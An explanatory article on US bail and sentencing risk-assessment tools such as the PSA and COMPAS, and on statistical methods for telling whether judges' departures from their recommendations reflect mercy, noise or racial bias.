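# Do judges' overrides of bail and sentencing algorithms add mercy or bias?

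## What the algorithms recommend and what judges may do with the advice

In the United States, a judge or magistrate decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and a judge chooses the sentence after a conviction. Both decisions rest partly on guesses about what the defendant will do. In many places the judge now has a risk score, a number or band calculated by a formula to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The score often comes with a recommendation, such as release without conditions. Judges are free to do something else, and many do. Researchers disagree about whether those departures reflect mercy, good use of facts the formula lacks, inconsistency, or prejudice.

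### Bail hearings and sentencing

More than 10 million people go to jail each year after an arrest. At the first hearing, the judge usually has a few minutes to review the charges and the prior record and decide on release (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*).

Federal law lists the options in order of severity, and state courts choose among broadly similar ones. Under the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), the judge starts with release on personal recognizance, which is a promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing up front. If that will not reasonably assure the defendant's return and other people's safety, the judge adds the least restrictive conditions that will. These can include a curfew, regular reporting, drug treatment or an order to stay away from the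 alleged victim. They can also include money bail, where the defendant pledges property or a surety guarantees payment if the defendant fails to appear. Detention is the last option and requires a hearing at which the defendant has a right to a lawyer. A finding of dangerousness needs clear and convincing evidence.

A federal judge may not set bail at an amount that keeps the defendant in jail. In state courts, money bail has often kept people in jail because they cannot pay, and litigation over it continues. *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a ruling in favour of the policy, which the Houston-area county adopted under a 2019 settlement. The settlement followed findings that cash bail there worsened poverty without meaningfully protecting the public.

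According to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt risk tools, judges choosing between release and detention may lawfully pursue only two aims: getting the defendant back to court and keeping the community safe. They may not use detention as punishment, because no one has yet proved the charges. Federal judges consider a defendant's family ties, job, health and length of residence, but the statute treats these as evidence about flight and danger, not as grounds for sympathy. Judges can still be lenient, because the law requires only *reasonable* assurance and leaves them to decide how much risk is reasonable.

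Sentencing follows different rules from bail. *Sentencing Factors*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, summarizes the federal rule that a sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to reflect the seriousness of the offence and punish it justly, to deter crime, to protect the public from the defendant, and to provide training or treatment. A risk score bears directly on protecting the public, somewhat on treatment, and hardly at all on what the person deserves. So a judge who spares a 19-year-old prison because the sentence would be out of proportion to the crime is pursuing an aim that Congress wrote into the statute. A bail judge who frees a dangerous defendant purely out of pity has a much weaker legal basis for doing so.

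### How a points-based tool works

In a 2019 survey about two thirds of responding counties used a pretrial tool, as Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, note. The tools vary a good deal. The District of Columbia's has 43 items, among them drug test results. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, one of the most prominent, has nine, and staff can fill them in from the arrest and court records without speaking to the defendant. APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets out which factors feed which prediction:

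| Outcome predicted | Factors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | Pending charge at arrest; any prior conviction; missed court date in the past two years; missed court date before that | Score from 1 to 6 |
| New arrest | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanour conviction; prior felony conviction; prior violent conviction; missed court date in the past two years; prior sentence to incarceration | Score from 1 to 6 |
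| New arrest for a violent offence | Current offence violent; current offence violent and defendant 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent conviction | Violence flag, present or absent |

Each factor carries points in proportion to the strength of its statistical link with the outcome. Staff add up the points and convert the totals to the two scales, where 1 is the best score, and to the flag. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. That account comes from *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges.

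The PSA's nine factors leave out the defendant's housing, job and family, the strength of the evidence, and everything about the charge except whether it is violent. Someone with a clean record accused of a first-degree violent offence will therefore score very low.

A second instrument, the Release Conditions Matrix, turns the scores into advice for the judge, and each jurisdiction writes its own. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes how a committee of local officials, usually including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jail staff, fills in a grid with the failure-to-appear score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. The committee enters a level of release in every box, and a separate table defines each level, from court-date reminders alone up to regular check-ins. Many committees also add exceptions, for example that a defendant facing certain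 serious violent charges should go to a higher level whatever the scores.

In its guide, APPR calls the entry in each box of the grid "presumptive", meaning a starting point for the judge, and rejects the word "recommendation". It also says the grid should leave out detention and money bail, because whether the state may hold someone is a legal question that needs its own hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do speak of algorithmic recommendations, and the word fits because a default can influence a busy judge. Here, a recommendation means the release, detention or sentencing option that a tool, or the local table used with it, attaches to a score.

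### The cut-off is a policy choice

Suppose a formula puts a defendant's chance of a new arrest at 35 per cent. Data cannot determine whether that is too high for release without conditions. A county that sets its threshold at 20 per cent will restrict many people who would not have been rearrested, while a threshold of 45 per cent will release more people who are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical. The PSA's designers cannot make that choice for a county. In the places that supplied the original data, a score of 1 on each scale went with a success rate of about 90 per cent, but a new county must choose its threshold before it has used the tool long enough to know its own rates.

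A count of judges' departures mixes two kinds of disagreement. A judge may disagree with the tool's prediction, or with what a local committee decided to recommend at that level of risk. For example, two counties might use the same tool and have similar defendants who score 4 on both scales, but one county's table recommends monthly check-ins and the other's recommends release with no conditions. If a judge in each county releases the defendant with no conditions, only the first has departed from the recommendation, though the two judges may agree entirely about the risk.

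### How accurate the tools are

The word "algorithm" suggests something more elaborate than most courts have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the great majority of deployed tools are simple scoring systems built with classical statistics. The one clear case of machine learning in actual use that they could identify was a system at the Pennsylvania parole board. (Machine learning is common in the research that compares algorithms with judges, so the algorithm in a study may be more sophisticated than any tool in a courthouse.)

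Researchers usually report accuracy as the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed, for example by missing court, had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. In a review of 11 studies, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, which they rated as mostly good to excellent by the field's standards. They also found three comparisons in which a tool predicted notably less well for defendants of colour than for white defendants. For sentencing tools, AUCs range from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

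A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. That leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to do better in particular cases, but it doesn't show that judges do. The case for the tools has always been comparative. Desmarais and colleagues, who defend them against calls for abolition, compare them with unaided human judgment, not with perfection.

Violent crime is even harder to predict because it is rare. Typically, no more than 1 to 3 per cent of people on pretrial release are arrested for a violent offence. At that rate, and given the tools' accuracy, most people flagged for violence will not be arrested for it while awaiting trial. A judge who releases one of them will usually see nothing go wrong, whether the reasons for the release were good or bad, so single cases are close to useless as evidence of a judge's skill.

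Accuracy became a public controversy over COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe designed for corrections departments. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared scores with later charges for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They found that the tool was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and wrongly marked white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe rejected the analysis, and several later academic papers criticised it. The dispute was about bias in the scores rather than in how judges use them.

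### Overrides, and why the law allows them

An override is a judge's decision that differs from the tool's recommendation. A lenient override treats the defendant less severely than recommended, as when the table calls for check-ins and the judge requires only a promise to return. A harsh override treats the defendant more severely, as when the judge sets money bail for someone recommended for release without it. Corrections staff sometimes use the word differently, to mean changing the score itself.

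Judges don't need special permission for either kind of override. APPR describes the PSA as information to weigh alongside the police report, the lawyers' arguments and anything the victim says, but it also advises jurisdictions to limit the situations that justify an exception, so that exceptions don't become the norm. For sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court went further in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and made independent judgment a duty.

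Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed a sentence that included six years of confinement. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula secret, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it was based partly on his sex.

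He lost, but the justices limited how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or let it settle whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may *consider* a score but may not *rely* on it.

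The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached that position for two reasons. First, a defendant has a right to an individual sentence, but the score comes from group data. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision can rate medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such tools in about 10 per cent of cases because of circumstances the tools miss, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. Second, COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending and treatment needs, but a sentence must also deter crime and reflect what the offender deserves.

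*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it concerns sentencing, not bail. It also doesn't settle how much risk scores affect decisions in practice. The trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

### Four readings of an override

A judge might release a defendant on his own recognizance even though his new-arrest score is 5 and the county's table prescribes monthly check-ins at that level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation that helps separate the possible explanations. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts, such as age and prior convictions. The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant information that the tool does not have and *ε* is noise, meaning influences with no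 real bearing on the risk. After making this prediction, the judge may weigh other aims in reaching a decision.

The judge may have information that the algorithm lacks (*U*). Perhaps the defendant missed court twice while he was homeless and now lives with his sister, who is in the courtroom. If so, his real risk is lower than his score suggests, and the override improves the prediction.

A judge may also accept a defendant's risk score and release him anyway, because he is caring for a sick parent and would lose his job if he had to attend check-ins across town. This is mercy, which means treating someone less severely than the usual standard calls for out of regard for his circumstances. The judge's leniency comes after the prediction, so it won't count in the judge's favor in any study of predictive accuracy.

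Noise (*ε*) is a third possibility. Perhaps the judge was tired or the defendant had a pleasant manner, and on another morning the same judge would have ordered the check-ins for the same man. Noise is harder to separate from private information than the notation suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as information and demeanour as noise, but a judge has to infer remorse largely from demeanour.

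The last possible explanation is discrimination. The judge may find the same record less alarming in a white defendant than in a Black one, which is a fault in *g*, or may assess the two alike and still give only one of them the benefit of the doubt. Discrimination can also coexist with the other explanations, since a judge can feel real compassion but more readily for some defendants than for others. In all four cases, the court file would contain the same two entries, a score of 5 and a release on recognizance.

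## How mercy, noise and bias could be told apart

Researchers can't tell from a single court file why a judge overrode the algorithm, so they look for patterns across hundreds of decisions. They first need to decide what pattern mercy, noise and bias would each produce.

### Mercy and what a person deserves

In *Punishment, Forgiveness, and Mercy*, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy (2026) defines mercy as a reduction, on moral grounds, of the punishment that crime control or the offender's own desert would reasonably seem to require. The words "on moral grounds" exclude corrupt leniency. His example is Angelo, the judge in *Measure for Measure* who promises to spare a condemned man if the man's sister will sleep with him. Angelo would not have been merciful even if he had meant to keep the promise. Motive is therefore part of the definition, which makes it hard to apply to court records because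 they seldom contain motives.

Murphy had earlier taken a stricter view of what judges may do. In *Mercy and Legal Justice*, Murphy (1986) argues that on standard retributive theories, giving an offender less punishment than he deserves is an injustice, and a judge should ask what justice requires rather than what compassion prompts. But he also thinks that a good theory of justice already covers much of what people call mercy. If prison would make a young offender suffer more than he deserves, a shorter term is simply the just sentence. Similarly, the legal scholar Paul Robinson (2011) observes in *Mercy, Crime Control & Moral Credibility* that a light sentence for a young first offender may look merciful, but it isn't mercy unless the offender deserved a heavier one.

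Martha Nussbaum's *Equity and Mercy* (1993) connects mercy with the Greek idea of *epieikeia*, an ability to "respond with sensitivity to all the particulars of a person and situation", together with a leaning towards leniency in punishment. She compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a whole life and not just the worst act in it. *Mercy in Context*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses a case of this kind, in which a woman has committed a premeditated murder and the law requires a fifty-year sentence. She once won a medal for bravery in the army, which has no bearing on her guilt and isn't mentioned in the sentencing rules. A judge who took years off her sentence because of the medal would be showing mercy in both Murphy's and Nussbaum's senses.

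A judge cannot show that kind of mercy at a bail hearing, because the defendant has not been convicted and so has no punishment to remit. The judge can still spare the defendant a precaution, such as weekly check-ins or detention, that the defendant's risk would normally call for. This is mercy only in the loose sense of leniency out of regard for someone's circumstances. A judge who is lenient with everybody is not merciful even in that sense, because that judge applies a different standard to all defendants regardless of their circumstances.

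Nussbaum's account also suggests that statistics will detect mercy more easily when it follows something close to a rule, such as leniency toward everyone under 25, because rules produce patterns in the data. Mercy that responds to the particulars of each life would be harder to detect, because the judge may never have the same reason twice.

### Noise and discrimination

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. One moody judge can produce it, but so can two consistent judges, one strict and one lenient, if a defendant's freedom depends on which one is on duty.

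Some of the information that only the judge has is useless for predicting risk, and relying on it can add noise. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives as examples details of a defendant's appearance and whether the local football team won that week. A judge who relies on such information has more of it than the algorithm but makes worse predictions.

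Discrimination needs a more careful definition, because a difference in release rates between Black and white defendants doesn't establish it. The two groups might differ in risk in ways that judges can see and researchers can't. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, therefore compare defendants who would behave in the same way if released. Let *D* be 1 if the judge would release a defendant and 0 if not, and let *Y*\* be 1 if the defendant would commit pretrial misconduct if released and 0 if not. The judge's level of discrimination is then

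Δ = E[ E(*D* | *Y*\*, white) − E(*D* | *Y*\*, Black) ]

The inner part is the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same *Y*\*. The outer E averages that difference over the defendants who would commit misconduct and those who would not. A positive average is an unwarranted disparity against Black defendants.

Prejudice can cause such a disparity, whether the judge dislikes Black defendants or holds a false stereotype about them. Statistical discrimination can also cause it, without any ill will. For example, if members of one group miss court more often, a judge who knows little about each defendant might use the group's average to raise her estimate of each member's risk. Her predictions may well improve, but a perfectly reliable member of that group may now wait in jail while an equally reliable defendant from another group goes home. Arnold and colleagues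 point out that the law forbids bail judges to treat people this way even when race does help predict risk. So a judge could predict misconduct better than the algorithm and still be discriminating.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

An invented court makes the problem of measurement easier to see. Its tool sorts 100 defendants into three groups and recommends release for the low-risk group and detention for everyone else:

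| Risk group | Defendants | Would commit misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 6 |
| Medium | 20 | 6 |
| High | 20 | 10 |

In each risk group, half the defendants are under 25, and half are Black and half white. Within each group, age and race make no difference to how defendants behave. Four judges each handle 100 defendants with this mix.

Judge Adams is generally lenient. She agrees with the tool about who is risky but thinks its threshold is too cautious, so she also releases the medium-risk group, making 20 lenient overrides. Of the 80 people she releases, 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 15 per cent. If she had followed every recommendation, she would have released 60 people, of whom 6 would have committed misconduct, a rate of 10 per cent.

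It would be a mistake to conclude that Adams has poor judgment. Anyone who starts with the safest defendants and keeps going will see the misconduct rate rise, because each new group is riskier than the last. A fair comparison has to hold the number of releases constant. Angelova and colleagues, who studied bail judges in one large city, do this by finding the score cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge did. They then subtract one misconduct rate from the other:

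gap = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

If the algorithm released 80 people, it would choose the low-risk and medium-risk groups, as Adams did. Its misconduct rate would also be 15 per cent, so her gap is zero. She released more people by overriding the algorithm, and some of them committed misconduct, but she chose whom to release exactly as well as the algorithm would have.

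The method, which builds on earlier simulations that put an algorithm in the judge's place, assumes that each judge ranks defendants from safest to most dangerous and releases them in that order up to a personal limit. The limit reflects how lenient the judge is, and the order reflects how well the judge predicts. Fixing the release rate removes the limit from the comparison, leaving only the order. A positive gap means that the judge's releases went worse than the algorithm's would have, and a negative gap means that they went better, perhaps because the judge had useful private information or made better use of the recorded facts. The gap has no bearing on whether Adams *ought* to release 80 people rather than 60.

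### Three judges with the same gap

Judge Brooks also trusts the tool's predictions, but he can't bring himself to jail young people. He releases the low-risk group and everyone else under 25. This comes to 80 people, as many as Adams released, but 14 of them commit misconduct: 6 from the low-risk group, 3 from the medium and 5 from the high. His misconduct rate is 17.5 per cent and his gap is 2.5 percentage points. He has a gap because he frees high-risk 20-year-olds while holding medium-risk 40-year-olds, not because he misjudges anybody's risk.

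Judge Cole is erratic. He releases the low-risk group, half of the medium-risk group and half of the high-risk group. Whom he releases from the last two groups depends on his mood. On average he too releases 80 people, of whom 14 commit misconduct. His gap is 2.5 points.

Judge Dunn is harsher to Black defendants. She follows the tool's recommendation for all of them but releases every white defendant, whatever the score. She therefore releases 30 Black defendants, 3 of whom commit misconduct, and 50 white defendants, 11 of whom do. Her total is again 14 out of 80, with a gap of 2.5 points. All 20 of her overrides are lenient, and all are for white defendants, so someone who read only her Black defendants' files would find no overrides.

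Brooks illustrates the problem of omitted payoffs, which are aims that a judge pursues but a study's measure of success leaves out. The study measures only misconduct, but Brooks also cares about keeping young people out of jail, so his compassion looks like bad prediction in the results. Angelova and colleagues accept that this could happen with real judges. They say that one could then still conclude that the judges had fallen short of their legal task, but not that they had misread the risk.

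Omitted payoffs can also arise when a judge cares more about one kind of misconduct than another. According to Arnold and colleagues, New York State told bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court. A judge there who released someone sure to appear but likely to be arrested again would have followed the rules, but a study that counted new arrests would have recorded a mistake. Researchers can check for this by counting missed court dates and new arrests separately. The problem is much worse at sentencing, which has several lawful aims, and Angelova and colleagues warn that it is hard to measure how discretion affects accuracy there at all.

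Brooks, Cole and Dunn have the same release rate, the same number of overrides and the same gap, but they have released different people. One way to tell them apart is to repeat the comparison separately within groups. Among defendants under 25, Brooks releases everyone, and an algorithm that had to release everyone would do no better. Among older defendants he releases only the low-risk group, which is also what the algorithm would choose. So his gap disappears once young defendants are compared only with young and old only with old. The full set of results looks like this:

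| Judge | Released beyond the low-risk group | Overall gap | Gap within age groups | Gap within racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | All medium-risk defendants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brooks | Everyone under 25 | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Cole | Half, according to mood | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Dunn | All white defendants | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

Angelova and colleagues run such checks by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. If a judge's poor results came only from favouring one of these groups, those results should fade when the comparison is limited to that group.

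The test works only for characteristics that somebody recorded. Suppose Brooks sympathized with defendants who had a sick parent at home, but no file mentioned the parents. His overrides would then follow no pattern in the data, and he would look exactly like Cole. The kind of mercy Nussbaum describes, which responds to the details of one life, is especially likely to be mistaken for noise.

Arithmetic can't separate Brooks from Dunn either. Each favours half the defendants, and their leniency leads to the same amount of extra misconduct. Telling them apart takes a moral and legal judgment that youth can be a decent reason for leniency and race can't. Murphy's 1986 essay lists race, along with sexual attractiveness and the ability to pay a bribe, among the things to which justice should be blind. In real courts the two patterns can also overlap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants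 in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, so a judge who was lenient only to the young would release more Black defendants as a side effect. This could hide a bias against Black defendants.

A gap of zero can also mislead, because it is a net figure. Suppose Brooks stayed lenient toward young defendants but also knew enough about other defendants to prevent two cases of misconduct without changing how many people he released. His rate would fall to 12 out of 80, giving him the same gap as Adams, even though he would be more merciful and better informed than she is.

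### What detained defendants would have done

No real court can fill in the last column of the table of risk groups. A defendant in jail cannot skip a court date, so nobody finds out whether detention was necessary. This gap, called the selective labels problem, matters because the algorithm would have released some of the people the judge detained.

In Brooks's case those people are the ten medium-risk defendants aged 25 or over. Three of them would have committed misconduct, but a researcher can't see that. If none of them would have, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 9 out of 80, or 11.25 per cent, and Brooks would be 6.25 points worse than the algorithm. If all ten would have, its rate would be 23.75 per cent and he would be 6.25 points better. Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with real cases. When they assumed first that none of the detained defendants would have committed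 misconduct, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

Judges with any skill will have detained the riskier people at each score, so released defendants will have behaved better than detained ones with the same scores would have. Estimates that assume the two groups would have behaved alike therefore make the algorithm look too good and the judges too bad. They are right only if the judges' choices among defendants with the same score had nothing to do with how those defendants would have behaved.

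Court rotas offer a better way. In many places the defendant goes before whichever judge is on shift, so judges working the same shifts see comparable people. Researchers call this as-good-as-random assignment. To learn how the algorithm would have performed at a given cut-off, they need only the average misconduct rate of everyone at or below it, because the algorithm would release that whole group. They don't need to know what each detained person would have done.

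If a judge released everyone in the group, the group's misconduct rate could be observed directly. Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody. Because the rota gives her the same mix of people as her colleagues, the misconduct rate she sees would hold for their defendants too. A generally strict judge would serve just as well if she agreed with the tool about this group and released them all.

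Where there is no such judge, researchers extrapolate from the judges they have. Suppose that some judges in the invented court release 80 per cent of the low-risk and medium-risk defendants, and 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct. Other judges release 90 per cent, and 13.5 per cent of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 15 per cent misconduct at a release rate of 100 per cent, which is the correct figure for the algorithm's 80 releases. The researcher can then subtract 15 from Brooks's 17.5 to find Brooks's gap without knowing anything about the ten individuals. Angelova and colleagues repeat the exercise at many cut-offs to give each judge a matching algorithm.

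Older methods that relied on court rotas usually needed a further assumption, that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would, plus some others. In practice this means assuming that all judges are equally good at spotting risk, which is part of what the research is trying to find out. Extrapolation avoids that assumption but requires the trend to continue. If the defendants whom almost every judge detains are far more dangerous than the rest, the true line bends upwards near the end, and a straight one will make the algorithm look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues also try lines that can bend, and a version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient real judge and puts bounds on the remainder. The result for any one judge is usually too imprecise to rely on, so they report the share of judges who do better or worse than the algorithm rather than grading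 individuals.

Arnold and colleagues measure unwarranted disparity with the same method, extrapolating separately for each race. In the invented court, this would give an average risk of 22 per cent for both races. Of Judge Dunn's 50 Black defendants, 11 would commit misconduct if released and 39 would not. She released 30 of the 50, and 3 of those committed misconduct, so she released 27 of the 39 harmless defendants, or 69 per cent. She released every harmless white defendant. A researcher can therefore tell that Dunn needlessly detained 12 Black defendants, but not which ones.

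The same subtraction shows that she released 3 of the 11 Black defendants who would commit misconduct and all 11 of the white defendants who would. Averaged over defendants who would and would not commit misconduct, her unwarranted disparity is 40 percentage points. The plain difference in her release rates, 100 per cent for white defendants and 60 per cent for Black defendants, is also 40 points, but only because the two groups in this example have the same risk. When the groups' average risks differ, the plain difference can overstate or understate a judge's discrimination.

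A researcher could not tell from Dunn's 40 points whether prejudice or statistical discrimination was at work in a real court. One common test compares the riskiest defendants of each race whom a judge is willing to release. If the white defendants in this group commit more misconduct than the Black defendants, the judge has been holding Black defendants to a stricter standard, which points to prejudice. The test can miss statistical discrimination, because a judge who releases everyone below the same estimated risk will pass even if she used race to make the estimate.

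## Simulations that put an algorithm in the judge's place

The best-known comparison of bail judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It uses 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a New York City judge had to decide whether to release a defendant. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court, then estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release.

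The judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, because the researchers built it after the cases had ended. A judge who released someone it ranked as very risky was therefore not overriding it. (New York judges did receive a release recommendation from a local nonprofit, based on a six-item checklist, but the simulation doesn't measure departures from that recommendation.) Every study of this kind has the same limit. A simulation can show that judges' ordinary choices turn out worse than a good forecast would have done, but not how the same judges would use the forecast if they had it. They might follow most of its warnings and reject only the ones they had reason to doubt. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did have a recommendation to accept or reject.

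### How the New York simulation worked

The algorithm used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has missed court before and whether he is under 25, and gives everyone who ends up in the same group the same estimated risk. One small tree makes a crude forecast, so boosting adds a second tree to predict the first one's errors, a third to predict the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The final estimate combines them all. Boosted trees can find that a recent missed court date matters more at some ages, or with some charges, than with others, whereas the PSA adds the same points for it for everybody. The New York algorithm used the current charge, the prior record and the defendant's age, but not race.

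The researchers dealt with the selective labels problem in part by comparing New York judges who worked in the same courthouse at similar times and so saw comparable defendants. Say the most lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter group releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90, remove the ten whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest, and compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the stricter judges' 80 did. Every defendant in the calculation was released, so no outcomes are missing.

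By this method, the stricter judges did badly. They reduced missed court dates by jailing more people than their lenient colleagues did, but they picked the extra people from across the risk scale. If they had picked the riskiest first, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 48 per cent as many extra people, or a 76 per cent larger reduction by jailing the same number.

This method lets the algorithm jail people whom lenient judges released, but not release people whom those judges jailed. To simulate a policy for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues had to let it do both. They estimated the missing outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They then varied the assumption that the two groups would behave alike, to see how much the results depended on it.

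### Fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail

If the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did, it would cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent. If it allowed as much crime as the judges did, it would cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. (A 2017 working paper gives 24.8 and 42.0 per cent.) Under more pessimistic assumptions about the jailed defendants, the reductions shrink to 14.4 per cent for crime and 18.5 per cent for jailing.

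The word "crime" is misleading in the main result. Kleinberg and colleagues use it to mean failure to appear in court, because that was the only risk bail judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The 24.7 per cent is therefore a reduction in missed court dates, not in offences such as robbery.

Judges had much of their trouble with the highest-risk defendants. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's summary of the study, *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, judges released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. People in that group missed court at 3.6 times the overall rate, and police rearrested them at 2.4 times the overall rate. Cautious use of private information does not easily explain so many of these releases. If the judges had known which of these defendants were safe, the ones they released should have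 behaved much better than the model predicted.

A more accurate rule could still have been worse for racial equality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked by running several versions of the algorithm, all of them jailing as many people as the judges had:

| Who decides | Change in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | none | 57.3% |
| Algorithm, ranking by risk alone | −24.7% | 59.8% |
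| Algorithm, matching the judges' racial shares | −24.6% | 57.3% |
| Algorithm, releasing each racial group at the same rate | −23.0% | 48.8% |

If the algorithm ranked defendants by risk alone, Black defendants would make up a slightly larger share of those jailed than they did under the judges. But requiring it to match the judges' racial shares, or even to release Black, Hispanic and white defendants at equal rates, would add almost no missed court dates. The judges could not have been giving up accuracy to protect racial equality, because the algorithm could improve both at once. However, equal release rates don't by themselves rule out unwarranted disparity.

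### What the judges might have wanted instead

Racial equality was one of several aims that might explain the judges' apparent mistakes. Judges may also have cared more about preventing violence than missed court dates, and so released people who were likely to miss court but unlikely to hurt anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by counting other kinds of misconduct. They found that the algorithm's choices would have reduced every category of crime they looked at, including violent crime, so the judges were not accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence.

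Sympathy is harder to test. A judge might release a risky defendant who would lose his job in jail, or who is the only person able to look after his children. Researchers could check for this by repeating the within-group comparison used for the invented Judge Brooks, this time among employed defendants and among parents. They would need good records of jobs and families, and even those don't show how badly a week in jail would hurt a particular household. The evidence from New York is much firmer on crime and race than on this kind of sympathy.

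The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, apparently out of mental habit. They tended to treat high-risk defendants as safe if the new charge was minor, and low-risk defendants as dangerous if it was serious. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, later named this "current offense bias". A judge hears about the charge first, while a long history of missed court dates appears further down the file.

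This may not all be error. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant accused of shoplifting may have estimated the risk correctly but thought jail was out of proportion to the offense, though bail law gives that reason little weight. Jailing a low-risk defendant because the accusation is serious is harder to defend, since it comes close to the pretrial punishment that the law forbids.

### Allowing for judges who want different things

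Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with all the judges pooled together. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, also studied the New York court system. In the 2022 version, Rambachan points out that the pooled comparison supports conclusions about judges' decisions only if every judge has the same aims, those aims don't vary with the kind of defendant, and all judges have equally good private information. Rambachan drops all three assumptions and examines each judge separately.

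If a judge may care about any characteristic of a defendant for its own sake, no pattern of releases can prove a mistake, because some set of preferences would justify it. The same is true if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all if released. A researcher therefore has to rule out some of these possibilities. Rambachan names the characteristics that may affect what a judge wants, such as race, and assumes that the others, such as a record of missing court, affect only what the judge expects the defendant to do. Rambachan then uses court rotas to put limits on how the jailed defendants could have behaved.

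The test then looks for defendants ranked in the wrong order of risk. Suppose that, among defendants of one race, a judge releases some with a certain kind of record, and 40 per cent of them miss court. She jails others with a different kind of record, and the rota shows that at most 25 per cent of them would have missed court if released. Private information can't explain this. If she had it and used it well, the people she released would be the safest with their kind of record and the people she jailed would be the riskiest with theirs, yet those she released still missed court more often than those she jailed would have. General leniency or strictness can't explain the result either, because it would move her cut-off without changing the order.

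At least 20 per cent of New York City judges failed this test for missed court dates, under a range of assumptions about which characteristics could affect the judges' aims. This figure is a minimum because judges who pass may also make mistakes that can't be proved from the data. The failures were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated too much alike. Kleinberg and colleagues found problems in the same groups using a method with much stronger assumptions, and this agreement is a good reason to believe that some of the misprediction is real.

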